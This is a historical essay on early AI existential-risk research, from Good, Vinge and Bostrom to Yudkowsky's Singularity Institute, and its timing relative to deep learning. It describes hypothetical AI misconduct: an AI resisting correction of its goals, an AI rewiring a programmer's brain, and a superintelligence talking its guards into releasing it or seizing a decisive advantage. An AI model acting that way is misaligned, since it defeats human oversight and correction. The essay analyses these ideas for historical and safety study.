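# Early research on AI existential risk and its meeting with the rise of deep learning

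## The two histories and the question of their timing

During the 2000s a small number of people, most of them outside university computer science departments, studied the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could destroy humanity. They wrote papers, set up a few small organisations and argued with one another on mailing lists. In about 2012 AI research changed direction, when researchers showed that neural networks, programs that learn from examples, worked far better when they were large and ran on fast enough hardware. Two years later, the worry about AI reached a wide public, chiefly through a book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. These events happened close enough together that their timing needs an explanation.

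### The terms

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) gave the field its central term. An existential risk is one where a bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He arrived at this definition by sorting risks by how many people they affect and whether those people can recover. A stolen car is personal and endurable, while a genocide is local and terminal. A world war fought with conventional weapons would be a global disaster but not an existential one, since humanity could eventually recover. The second half of the definition also covers futures where humanity survives, such as one where a world government permanently halts technological progress. That clause probably reflects the fact that several of the early researchers were transhumanists, members of a movement for using technology to extend human life and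 abilities. To a transhumanist, a humanity that stays as it is has lost most of what it could have had.

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) means AI that can do most intellectual tasks about as well as people can. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined *superintelligence* as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including general wisdom and social skills. This excludes chess programs. It also excludes the scientific community, which can do things that no individual can but is not an intellect (nobody, he pointed out, can hold a real-time conversation with it). The definition does not specify how a superintelligence would be built. Bostrom (1998), in *FAQ*, a set of answers he sent to a mailing list, gave "a classical AI or a neural network" as examples, so the concept was not tied to the AI of the 1990s.

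*Alignment* is the task of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. In an example of failure from Bostrom's 2002 paper, somebody asks a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. The machine acts without malice, on a goal that somebody specified badly. The early researchers mostly used other words for the task. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, the first organisation in this history, wrote of "Friendly AI", and others wrote of "the control problem". In *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field, Burden and colleagues (2023) call a system aligned if it behaves according to the values of some particular entity, which may be a person, an institution or humanity as a whole, so a system could be perfectly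 aligned with its owner and still endanger everyone else.

### Ideas before 2000

The worry long predates the people who took it up in the 2000s. Turing (1951), in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, said that thinking machines would before long outstrip human powers, and that people should at some stage expect them to take control. The novelist Samuel Butler had predicted much the same in 1863, but Turing was a mathematician who worked on computers. The statistician I. J. Good then supplied a mechanism, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). A machine that far surpassed every person at all intellectual activities would also surpass them at designing machines. It could therefore design a better machine, which could design a better one again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good named this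 an "intelligence explosion", though his premises don't determine its speed. If each better design took much longer to find than the one before, machines would improve slowly. He called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build it before the end of the century. He wanted it early, since he believed that human survival depended on it, and he expected it to run on "vast artificial neural circuitry". *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser's timeline of such ideas on the online forum LessWrong, traces the explosion argument back to a 1959 text in which Good was writing about perceptrons, an early kind of neural network.

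In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993), a mathematician at San Diego State University, said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He complained that Good had not followed his own reasoning to its most disturbing consequence, that such a machine would not be anyone's tool, and he named the physical extinction of the human race as one possible result. He argued that confinement would fail because a machine that thinks a million times faster than its guards would have, in effect, years to devise "helpful advice" that would incidentally free it. He also did not expect governments to hold back, because the economic and military advantage of each advance was so great that a ban would only ensure that someone else got there first. Vinge conceded that enthusiasts had been making claims like his for thirty years. By the end of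 2000, Good's deadline had also passed, and no such machine was close to being built.

### AI around the year 2000

Programs at the time were each built for one kind of job, and people entered much of the knowledge by hand. Bostrom gave CYC as the extreme case. It was an encyclopedia-like store of facts and rules, with a program for drawing inferences from them. A team had been typing in its contents for over a decade.

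A neural network instead learns from examples. It consists of many simple connected units, and each connection has a strength, a number called a weight. A unit multiplies the numbers that reach it by the weights on their connections, adds up the results and passes on a number based on the sum. To teach a network to tell cats from dogs, a researcher feeds in thousands of labelled photographs. The weights start out arbitrary, so the first answers are arbitrary too. After each answer, the training program compares it with the label, works out which way to move each weight to reduce the error, and moves it a little.

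A single unit with inputs of 1 and 2, and both weights set at 0.1, has an output of 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.3. If the right answer is 1, the error is 0.7. A simple rule shifts each weight by a tenth of the error multiplied by that weight's input, which makes the weights 0.17 and 0.24. The output is now 0.65, so one step has halved the error. Large networks arrange their units in layers, and backpropagation works back from the last layer to the first to calculate the correction for every weight. Repeated corrections can train a network to recognise cats without anyone writing down what a cat looks like. *Deep learning* is the training of networks with many layers.

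Neural networks were decades old by 2000 and out of favour. In 1998 Bostrom gave two reasons to doubt them. Backpropagation worked for networks of up to a few thousand units but "doesn't scale well", because training time tended to rise dramatically with size. It also needed an error figure for every output, and it was unclear where those figures would come from outside well-defined specialised tasks. Bostrom was a philosopher reporting on other people's work, so his account is better evidence of what an interested reader could learn at the time than of what specialists believed. He still placed his hopes in machines that learn somewhat as brains do, once hardware was fast enough, and he thought CYC's method would never persuade a sceptic.

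Bostrom estimated when computers would match the brain's processing power. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, each with about 5,000 connections carrying some 100 signals a second at about 5 bits each, or roughly 10¹⁷ operations a second. The roboticist Hans Moravec, working from the known behaviour of the retina, had arrived at 10¹⁴. The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10¹². With speeds doubling every 12 to 18 months, the best machines would reach Moravec's figure between 2004 and 2008, and the higher one between 2015 and 2024. Bostrom argued in his paper for expecting superhuman AI within the first third of the new century. Vinge had also based his dates largely on the trend in hardware, and both men took the prospect seriously at a time when software offered little encouragement.

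Academic work on catastrophe from AI hardly existed. In 2002 Bostrom, then in Yale's philosophy department, quipped that scholars had written more about the dung fly than about existential risks. He gave no count, but he suggested that scholars neglected these risks because the technologies were new, the subject was speculative and belonged to no single discipline, and people dislike thinking about depressing things. The subject also lacked respectability. Even the astronomer Martin Rees, who wrote a book about the century's dangers, *Our Final Century*, placed Vinge and the futurist Ray Kurzweil at the edge of "the visionary fringe" or beyond it, as Burden and colleagues recount. Much of the discussion took place outside academia, notably on the extropians mailing list, which dated from 1991. Muehlhauser traces to that list many of the ideas that Bostrom and Yudkowsky later developed in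 public.

### The dates side by side

Most of the dates for risk research below come from *Timeline of AI safety*, an online chronology.

| Years | Research on risk from AI | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–2003 | Yudkowsky and two others found the Singularity Institute (2000); Bostrom publishes *Existential Risks* (2002) | An old technique, workable up to a few thousand units by Bostrom's account of 1998 |
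| 2005–2008 | Bostrom founds the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford (2005); Steve Omohundro publishes *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) | Computing power for training leading AI systems of all kinds doubles about every two years, as it has since 1960 |
| 2012 | Bostrom publishes *The Superintelligent Will*, on the motives of advanced AI | Better hardware makes deep networks practical; one of them wins an image-recognition contest |
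| 2013–2014 | The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk opens (2013); Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence* (2014) | Computing power for leading systems now doubles within months |
| 2015 | Researchers meet in Puerto Rico; an open letter on AI appears; Elon Musk and Sam Altman back a new laboratory, OpenAI | A network learns to play most of a set of Atari video games at human level |
| 2016 | The grant-maker Open Philanthropy makes AI safety a focus area | A program built on neural networks beats a world champion at Go |

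The acceleration after 2012 is clear, but its size is less so. Burden and colleagues give a doubling time of 3.4 months in their text, but their chart, which draws on data published in 2022, shows 5.7 months until around 2015 and 9.9 months after that.

By these dates, the research began before the breakthroughs. The Singularity Institute was founded twelve years before the turning point of 2012, and Bostrom's paper on existential risk came out ten years before it. Public attention, however, coincided with the rise of deep learning. *Superintelligence* came out two years into that rise and won praise from Musk and Bill Gates, and the conference, the letter and the grant-making followed within another two years. Burden and colleagues credit the book and deep learning jointly with drawing talent and money into the field, but they say only that the book's publicity "may have contributed".

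The ten-year lead also depends on the starting date. Good's paper came 47 years before 2012 and Turing's talk 61 years before, and with gaps that long there is no coincidence to explain. The count starts in 2000 because the subject then gained its own organisation and people who stayed with it. Good had already proposed an association to consider the implications of ultraintelligent machines in 1970, and hoped that people would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980.

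### The question

The timing could be a coincidence. On this account, a handful of people with an unusual interest in existential risk from AI found one another in the 1990s, a separate group of researchers got neural networks to work in 2012, and the two events were unrelated.

The two histories may also share a cause. The obvious candidate is growth in computing power, on which Vinge and Bostrom based their forecasts and which later made deep networks practical. Or one history may have influenced the other. People who took superintelligence seriously might have put their money or careers into building AI, and the success of deep learning might have led people to pay attention to old arguments that they would have ignored in 2002.

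Hindsight also affects which early predictions get credit. Bostrom's 2002 ranking of sudden ways humanity could go extinct, which he offered only as a basis for discussion, put badly programmed superintelligence fourth, behind the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the shutdown of a computer simulation in which humanity might unknowingly be living. If molecular nanotechnology had been the surprise of 2012, readers would now be admiring the first item on the list instead. A reader commenting on Muehlhauser's timeline made a related objection, calling it cherry-picked because it left out the sceptics.

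Was the timing chance, did the two histories share a cause, did one influence the other, or does the timing only stand out because we are looking back from a world in which deep learning succeeded? And does the explanation for the research's early start also explain why the public began to listen when it did?

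## The Singularity Institute, 2000 to 2012

Eliezer Yudkowsky, then twenty, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in July 2000 to build a superintelligence quickly. His co-founders, Brian and Sabine Atkins, provided the first money. The name came from Vinge's word for the point at which machines overtake human intelligence, which Yudkowsky had been writing about since 1996. The online *Timeline of the rationality community* dates the first message on SL4, a mailing list about transhumanism and superintelligent AI, to February 2000.

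### From building it to preventing it

Yudkowsky described his early views in a series of blog essays in September 2008. He wrote in *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* that the idea between 1996 and 2000 was "to get a superintelligence, any superintelligence, as fast as possible". He favoured trying every method at once, from evolutionary programming to improvised rules of thumb, in something like an open-source Manhattan Project.

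Yudkowsky at first saw no danger in building a superintelligence because he thought it would work out what was morally right and do it, a belief he looked back on in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*. He reasoned that if some things really are right, a superintelligence would discover them better than people could, and if nothing is right, no outcome is worse than any other, including human extinction, so building it was no mistake in either case. He later decided he had been wrong to assume that any mind that understood a moral truth would be compelled to act on it.

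Yudkowsky's first doubt came in 2000. As he recounted in *That Tiny Note of Discord*, it occurred to him that people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life had no meaning. Brian Atkins, who was already funding the institute, presumably had this preference, and Yudkowsky did not want to take his money under false pretenses. He began working out how a programmer might give an AI a fallback morality. Through 2001 he considered this a contingency plan for an unlikely case, and he still intended to start writing code as soon as the institute had enough money.

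Yudkowsky gave up that plan in late 2002, according to *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008). He changed his mind because of a device in a science fiction story he was trying to write, which forced a chosen outcome to happen without thinking. *My Naturalistic Awakening* explains that he came to see the device, natural selection and human intelligence as optimisation processes, his term for anything that pushes the future into a narrow range of possibilities. Such a process does not necessarily have a good target. He looked again at the AI he had designed in 1997 and concluded that it would have wiped out humanity to no purpose, turning everything within reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run.

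Yudkowsky wrote these memories down six years later and admitted that he was unsure of the order of events and even of the years. One reader who remembered the period thought that most of the change had happened about a year earlier. Yudkowsky's older texts help to date it. In a 2004 essay he wrote that he had made his great mistake about morality at sixteen and had acknowledged the problem at twenty, and he turned twenty-one in September 2000. By June 2001 he was stating in print that most forms of unfriendly AI would cause human extinction. So the worry dates from 2000, within months of the founding, and the decision to stop and solve the problem before building anything came about two years later. The institute's interest in the danger grew out of its wish to build a superintelligence, which Yudkowsky had taken seriously as a project before he saw it as a threat. This partly explains why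 that interest began so early.

### Creating Friendly AI

The statement of June 2001 comes from *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a design document of nearly book length. It defined Friendly AI as "the production of human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" by systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. Because this definition includes systems far more intelligent than people, Yudkowsky ruled out any safeguard that depends on the AI being stupid or believing something false. He also assumed that nobody could restrain such an AI by force.

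He started from a problem with fixed goals. Suppose an AI has three final goals, G1, G2 and G3, and its programmers decide that G3 was a mistake. If the AI lets them delete G3, its future self will work only for G1 and G2, whereas if it stops them, its future self will work for all three. Stopping them better serves its present goals, so an AI that is certain of its goals has a reason to resist correction, even though nobody gave it a wish to resist.

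Unlike its final goals, the means an AI has chosen are open to correction. If it pursues S1 only because it expects S1 to bring about G1, and then learns that S1 won't, it drops S1. Yudkowsky proposed to make final goals correctable in a similar way. The AI would treat its stated goals as hypotheses about what friendliness is, and its programmers as people who know something about the answer. He called this "external reference semantics", since the true goal lies outside the AI, which can be wrong about it.

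He gave a numerical example in which an action X is friendly in 90,000 of 100,000 possible worlds, so the AI is 90 per cent confident that X is friendly. In those 90,000 worlds, the programmers say that X is friendly in 72,000, say nothing in 17,991 and wrongly object in 9. If they also object in 9,000 of the 10,000 worlds where X is unfriendly (a figure chosen here for illustration), an AI that hears an objection could be in any of 9,009 worlds, and X is friendly in only 9 of them. Its confidence therefore falls from 90 per cent to about 0.1 per cent. This gives the AI its own reason to listen, because an objection is good evidence about whether X serves its goal.

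Yudkowsky also described how a partly correct design could fail. A programmer tells an AI to love its mother and father, and the AI starts turning the universe into copies of the programmer. If the AI is certain of this goal, it ignores his protests. If its real goal is instead his satisfaction with its goals, it offers to rewire his brain so that he is satisfied. In another version, the AI accepts the correction but has already converted the American Midwest. It pauses for a few seconds and asks what he meant only after further changes, including practice with its own past mistakes.

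The brain-rewiring case shows the weak point of the scheme. If programmers type messages that raise or lower the probability of a goal, an AI may come to pursue the messages instead of what they are about. Yudkowsky warned that attaching probabilities to goals gives only "the temporary illusion of flexibility". He proposed a fuller account of how the AI should understand where its goals came from and what the programmers had been trying to do. This was a prose specification for an AI that could already form beliefs about programmers, intentions and mistakes, and nobody knew how to build one.

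The document's policy chapter also addresses timing. Yudkowsky argued that computing power makes AI easier to build but does not make friendliness easier. He pictured the intelligence a researcher needs to create AI falling slowly until the best project of the day had enough. With enough computing power, "any good hacker" could create AI, and with a great deal more, somebody might do it by accident. Methods such as directed evolution, in which a computer breeds programs and keeps the ones that work, would then work at least as well as deliberate design, but would make friendliness harder to achieve. He thought humanity might then survive a race among ten leading projects, "but not a hundred".

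This links hardware to AI more strongly than the dates that Vinge and Bostrom drew from hardware trends, because it also predicts which *kind* of AI more computing power would favour. In 2001 Yudkowsky opposed regulating the technology or giving it up, and did not conclude that anyone should slow down. He expected friendliness to take less than a tenth of a project's programming effort, and hoped that a friendly AI would protect people from other dangers such as nanotechnology.

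### Coherent Extrapolated Volition

*Creating Friendly AI* dealt mainly with how an AI could correct its goals. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) discussed what those goals should be. He thought this was the smaller part of the problem, and that the harder part was giving a self-modifying AI any stable goal that did not kill everyone by default. An AI trained to make people smile, for example, might fill the solar system with tiny smiling faces.

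The proposal begins from the difference between what people ask for and what they want. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. Anyone who knows this and hands him box A has done what he asked without helping him. Yudkowsky called what Fred would choose if he knew the facts his "volition", and working it out "extrapolation". The extrapolation is short in this case, since Fred would agree as soon as someone opened the boxes. It can be much longer for a question like how to program an AI, which Fred might have to study for years before he held any opinion.

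For humanity as a whole, the AI would work out what people would wish for under four changes:

- They know more, as Fred does after seeing inside the boxes.
- They think faster, or better, and so notice solutions they had missed.
- They are more the people they wish they were. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred but also wants to be free of hatred, the killing drops out of his volition.
- They have "grown up farther together", since people change their minds through contact with one another and not alone in a padded cell.

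The AI would then act only where the resulting wishes agree, or cohere. Suppose that, of a hundred people in a new country, fifty-five want everyone to drive on the right and forty-five want the left, and each side holds its view because it believes its rule will mean fewer deaths. If driving on the right really is safer, the forty-five would change their minds on learning it. All hundred would then agree, and the AI could act on their shared wish. Yudkowsky had used a similar case in 2001.

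Suppose that sixty of the same people mildly want to build a road across a meadow, and ten strongly want to keep the meadow because their parents are buried there. The rest have no view, and learning more would not change anyone's mind. They would build the road if the majority decided. Under Yudkowsky's proposal the strength of a wish also counts, so if each of the ten cares seven times as much as each of the sixty, the totals are 70 against 60 and the majority would not prevail. These weights are invented. Yudkowsky said only that a weak, confused preference of 60 per cent of humanity might lose to a strong, clear preference of 10 per cent, and he gave no formula for measuring such preferences.

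He added that the AI should need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If people's volition was too contradictory or unpredictable to work out, the AI should leave the question open, call a programmer or shut itself down rather than guess.

Coherent Extrapolated Volition was attractive because its programmers would not have to settle ethical questions themselves. Yudkowsky scorned plans to give an AI a short list of moral principles. He argued that if people care about hundreds of things and the list covers ten, the AI will sacrifice the others whenever they get in the way. It might, for example, keep everyone safe by taking away their liberty. A list written in 2004 would also leave no room for moral progress. Yudkowsky meant the scheme only as a first step. The AI would replace itself if people's extrapolated wish was for a different arrangement, or switch itself off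 if their wish was for no such AI at all.

Yudkowsky himself raised several of the serious objections. The programmers still choose the first definition of volition, and different reasonable definitions might lead to different final answers. He was not sure that the method would bring out the better side of human nature. He also said that a politician who claimed to follow Fred's true wishes while Fred protested would deserve no trust, but argued that an AI would not share the human tendency to abuse such a claim. That defence assumes that the hard problem of building such an AI has been solved. He changed his mind about some of the rules within two days of writing them, left the change in the text, and warned that he might scrap the whole idea in 2005.

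### The argument for a wider readership

Yudkowsky's chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a 2008 collection that Bostrom edited with the astronomer Milan Ćirković, made the case for taking AI risk seriously to readers who had never seen the mailing lists. It discusses at length why people misjudge the subject but contains little about how to build a friendly AI. Yudkowsky wrote there, and again at the start of a later essay, *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, that the greatest danger of AI is that people conclude too early that they understand it.

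He argued that the most common error is to expect an AI to resemble a person. All human minds share one basic design, so people have never needed to imagine a mind with a different one. They picture an AI that comes to resent its masters, or one that becomes kind as it becomes wise, but neither follows from intelligence. An AI could also destroy humanity without being hostile, as Bostrom's example of the giant calculator had shown.

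People also underestimate how suddenly AI might improve. Yudkowsky compared self-improvement with the first nuclear reactor, which physicists built up layer by layer in Chicago in 1942. A reactor's behavior depends on how many further fissions each fission causes on average. At 0.9994, a single fission leads to a chain of about 1,700 before the reaction dies out, but at 1.0006 the reaction can keep growing. Similarly, if each improvement an AI makes to itself leads on average to slightly fewer than one further improvement, progress eventually stops, but if it leads to slightly more than one, the improvements keep multiplying. Just before the threshold, very little would look different from outside. The analogy explains how a sudden jump could happen, but it does not establish that AI has such a threshold.

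He then distinguished two kinds of failure. In a philosophical failure, programmers build what they intended, but the result is bad. For instance, someone who programmed an AI to bring about communism would have specified the means when they should have specified the ends, and the AI could never learn that the programmer had been wrong about the means. In a technical failure, the AI does not do what its programmers expected. Since a sufficiently powerful AI might not allow a second attempt, he concluded that the work on friendliness had to come before the AI, and that researchers had to choose methods with friendliness in mind from the start.

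### What he made of neural networks

The chapter illustrates technical failure with a story about US Army researchers who train a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks, using photographs of forest with and without tanks. The network classifies the photographs perfectly, including ones held back for testing, but fails when the Army tries it. The pictures with tanks had all been taken on cloudy days, and the network had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. The story is probably a legend, since nobody has found the original experiment, but a trained system really can pass every test its makers think of and still have learned something other than what they intended.

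Yudkowsky dismissed neural networks as a route to general intelligence. In blog posts of November 2008, including *Logical or Connectionist AI?* and *Failure by Analogy*, he objected to supporters presenting them as the alternative to the hand-written logic of older AI. He considered this successful marketing, since researchers had many other methods, especially ones based on probability. He also thought that an artificial network's resemblance to the brain was a poor reason to expect intelligence from it. He compared builders who copy a brain's connectedness without knowing why brains work to people who put feathers on a machine and expect it to fly.

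This was partly a prediction about what would work and partly a judgement about safety. He wanted AI's makers to understand how it worked. His 2004 essay had listed projects that were easier than Friendly AI but would all end in human extinction. One was to probe around for "a few things that work (not necessarily understanding why they work)", which describes much of later deep learning fairly well. He had also written that growing computing power would help people who worked this way. He therefore had most of the argument for expecting a method like deep learning to succeed, but in 2008 he still did not expect neural networks to succeed.

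### The debate with Robin Hanson

Late in 2008 Yudkowsky spent several weeks arguing with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, about how AI would arrive. Both expected machines to transform the world, but they disagreed about whether one project could suddenly pull far enough ahead of the others to decide the outcome alone. Hanson and Yudkowsky later collected the exchange in a book, along with a live debate they held in 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street.

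Yudkowsky thought a small team with enough insights into the design of minds might go from obscurity to dominance in weeks or even less. He argued that human brains had so far made all the improvements in technology while staying much the same themselves, but in Good's intelligence explosion the designer would improve too. He pointed to human evolution, where fairly modest changes to an ape's brain had produced a species that could go to the Moon. He therefore expected progress to depend on a few deep insights. In his closing statement, *What I Think, If Not Why*, he gave the example of Bayes nets, diagrams that record which facts bear directly on which others, so that a computer can reason about probabilities without considering every possible combination.

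Drawing on economic history, Hanson estimated that the human economy had doubled about every quarter of a million years when people lived by hunting, about every thousand years under farming, and about every fifteen years since the industrial revolution. He thought another such change might bring doublings within weeks or months. But no single farm or factory had taken over the world in the earlier changes, because innovations spread through trade, copying and theft. He expected the next change to come from emulations, which are software copies of particular human brains. He also thought that intelligence consisted largely of many useful pieces of knowledge rather than a single general principle, so he defended CYC, a database of facts typed in by hand. Yudkowsky thought CYC's entries were mostly labels that meant something only to its programmers.

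The two men disagreed mainly about whether improvements in AI are few and large or many and small, and how easily they pass from one project to another. Large improvements that work only in the system where they were discovered could let one project pull far ahead, while small ones that are easy to copy would let other projects keep up. Neither man had much evidence, because no AI in 2008 could improve itself in any general way. They also didn't expect what came next, a fairly simple learning method that improved steadily as companies gave it more data and computing power.

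Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind two years later, disagreed with Yudkowsky for different reasons. In a comment on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he wrote that anyone who tried to solve friendliness without a concrete AI design would probably miss important things. He also thought that the solution would take longer than building the first powerful AI, so a project that waited for it was unlikely to finish first. Another reader replied that there is no point in arriving sooner at a bad outcome. That is true, but it doesn't answer Legg's second point, because a cautious project would protect nobody if another project finished first.

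### Blogs, conferences and money

The debate took place on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog about errors in human reasoning. Hanson and Yudkowsky were its main authors from 2006 to 2009, and Bostrom's institute at Oxford sponsored it. In February 2009 Yudkowsky started *LessWrong*, a community site on the same subject where anyone could post. Most of his essays there were about how to think, and he presented AI as the case where clear thinking mattered most. The two sites gave the institute a sizeable readership that had followed its reasoning from the beginning, which its technical papers had not done. Its critics wrote there too, and some of the sharpest objections to its work appeared on *LessWrong*.

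The institute reached a different audience through the Singularity Summit, a conference it held every year from 2006 to 2012, according to *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The first took place at Stanford University with money from Peter Thiel, a PayPal co-founder who became one of the institute's main donors. The Summits brought its staff together with investors and AI researchers, and DeepMind's founders made contact with Thiel through the 2010 Summit.

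The institute remained small. In 2011 its offices were four apartments in Berkeley. Its *December 2012 Newsletter* announced a winter appeal in which a few large donors would match up to $115,000 in public donations until 5 January. MIRI's *March Newsletter* (2013) reported that the drive ran until 20 January and raised $230,000 for the work of 2013, including the matching money. An organisation raising money on this scale had little prospect of building a superintelligence before anyone else, whatever the merits of its designs.

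Michael Vassar was president of the institute from 2009 to 2012. Luke Muehlhauser, who wrote the timeline of early ideas on AI risk, became executive director in 2011 and was responsible for answering the institute's most thorough critic.

### Karnofsky's critique

Holden Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors. In May 2012 he posted *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* on LessWrong, explaining why he would not recommend the institute. He accepted that advanced AI might be dangerous, but argued that the institute's work might not reduce the danger and could even increase it.

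Karnofsky supposed that the institute had developed a theory of friendliness and an argument that its AI was safe, and that a hundred of the world's most able and relevant experts had checked the argument and found no fault. He still put the chance of disaster above 90 per cent if someone switched the AI on. He reasoned that people had never tried anything of the kind before, that complicated arguments untested by experiment usually turn out to contain a mistake, and that an AI pursuing a goal with overwhelming power leaves no room for error.

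Karnofsky then proposed a safer kind of machine. He distinguished an *agent*, which works out the action that would best achieve a goal and carries it out, from a *tool*, which only shows the result to a person. Google Maps, for example, calculates the best route to the airport and displays it with some alternatives, but does not drive the car. He saw no reason why a far more intelligent program could not work in the same way. People could check its advice for mistakes and change the question. Most software already worked like this, so he expected general AI to start out as a tool, and he thought the institute had overlooked this possibility.

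He argued that the institute's plan therefore depended on a long chain of assumptions. Somebody would have to build a powerful agent before powerful tools had changed the situation. A theory of friendliness worked out years in advance would have to fit a design that nobody had yet seen, and the agent's builders would have to use the theory. Each assumption might be plausible by itself, but the plan needed all of them to be true. He also rejected the argument that the number of lives at stake made even a tiny chance of success worth paying for, since that reasoning would justify a donation to almost anyone with a dramatic enough story.

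In the last part, on the institute itself, Karnofsky found few impressive endorsements from outside experts and little sign that it had tested its ideas in ways that risked failure. Its staff seemed to him to consider themselves unusually rational without having the achievements to support that belief.

Yudkowsky replied in June, mostly about tools. He said that Karnofsky could not fairly blame the institute for neglecting an obvious answer when earlier writers on superintelligence had not proposed it either. He also thought the comparison with Google Maps was misleading, because its programmers know exactly what counts as a good route and a user can judge one at a glance. A plan to cure a disease or reorganise an economy would have thousands of consequences. To choose which ones to mention, the program would need a good model of what people care about, which is much of the original problem.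 If the plan was too complicated for people to check, their approval would offer little protection.

On the hundred experts, he answered that mathematical proof had a more limited purpose than Karnofsky supposed. It was meant to keep the AI's goal intact while the AI rewrote itself many times, and could not guarantee that the goal was a good one. If each of a million rewrites had an independent one-in-a-million chance of damaging the goal, the goal would have only about a 37 per cent chance of surviving them all. This is a good reason to want proofs for the rewrites, but it does not address Karnofsky's main worry, that the fault would lie in an assumption outside the proof.

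Muehlhauser's reply in July dealt more with the organisation. He conceded much of the criticism of how the institute had been run, pointed to improvements since he had taken over, and defended the case for research on the problem. By the end of the exchange, the two sides agreed more about the importance of the subject than about whether this institute was the right place to study it.

### The new name

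The institute changed its name soon afterwards, in 2013. In December 2012 it had sold the Singularity Summit to Singularity University, a separate organisation, and agreed as part of the sale to give up its name so that people would stop confusing the two organisations. It announced its new name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, on 30 January 2013. In the announcement, MIRI (2013) explained that researchers had said they would feel awkward working somewhere with a narrow or "partisan" name. Some accounts date the renaming to 2012, the year of the agreement.

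The institute had by then handed its teaching of rational thinking to a new organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality. After selling the conference, it planned to do only research, and it put most of the money from the sale into a separate fund for a "Friendly AI team".

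## The academic arguments, 2002 to 2012

While Yudkowsky's institute developed its position on mailing lists and blogs, a few people put the same concern into academic papers. Bostrom, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher David Chalmers wrote the main ones. They broke the concern into separate claims, so that a critic could accept one and reject another. By 2012 the argument had four steps:

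1. Almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a very intelligent machine need not care about people. Bostrom named this the *orthogonality thesis*.
2. Machines with very different final goals would have reason to seek the same means, such as survival and resources. He called this *instrumental convergence*.
3. The first superintelligence might gain a decisive advantage, so that nobody else could stop it.
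4. Such a machine is therefore dangerous by default, unless its designers manage to give it a goal that protects people.

No single paper argued for all four at length, and they did not appear in this order.

### From extinction in general to paperclips

Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) grew out of a talk at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit interested in nanotechnology. He announced a draft and asked readers for comments in a short notice from the institute, *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, and then published the paper in a peer-reviewed journal.

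The paper covers every kind of existential risk, which Bostrom sorted into four categories. A "bang" is sudden extinction. In a "crunch", humanity survives but never develops much further. In a "shriek", it reaches an advanced future that contains only a narrow part of what was possible and desirable. In a "whimper", such a future slowly loses whatever made it valuable. A badly programmed superintelligence could cause a bang by killing everyone, or a shriek by taking over and pursuing its mistaken goals. A correctly programmed one could also cause a shriek, if a small group controlled it and imposed their own values on everyone else.

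In his 2002 paper, Bostrom thought it would be misguided to put the chance of an existential disaster from all causes below 25 per cent. He called this a subjective opinion and gave no calculation for it. Other estimates from the period were no firmer. Bostrom (2009) counted only three serious books and one major paper on the subject. He reported that the philosopher John Leslie put the chance of humanity failing to survive the next five centuries at 30 per cent, and that Martin Rees gave humanity no better than even odds of surviving the twenty-first century. Leslie relied partly on the "Doomsday argument", which infers an early end from the fact that we are alive so early in human history. Bostrom had argued in 2002 that applying this argument to humanity's actual situation was a mistake.

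Bostrom's definition of existential risk also drew criticism later. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects that it sets the bar needlessly high, treating planetary violence and mass suffering as lesser matters if humanity can recover from them. Bostrom had written that calling a disaster endurable did not make it acceptable. But the definition directs attention towards risks like AI, where the worst case is total catastrophe, and away from more familiar disasters.

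A year later, Bostrom devoted a paper to superintelligence, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), and introduced the paperclip example there in two short passages. He first imagined a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and which would resist any attempt to change that goal. He then described how a well-meaning team might create such a machine by making a serious mistake in designing its goal system, after which it turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. Unlike the mathematical problem in his 2002 example, this goal has no natural end, because the machine could always make another paperclip.

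The paper also contains an early version of the claim about decisive advantage. Bostrom thought that getting from human-level AI to superintelligence might take days rather than years, and that the first superintelligence would quite possibly have no rival. Like Vinge, he doubted that confinement would hold, since the machine might persuade its guards to let it out. The "preliminary experimental evidence" he cited was Yudkowsky's AI-box experiment, a role-playing game in which a person played the AI. The game shows that one person can sometimes persuade another, which is weak evidence about machines.

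Bostrom was nevertheless fairly optimistic. Yudkowsky had argued in 2001 that an AI certain of its goals has a reason to protect them. This is why the paperclip machine would resist correction, but Bostrom pointed out that, for the same reason, a superintelligence that started out friendly would not choose to stop being friendly. He concluded that people should build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible".

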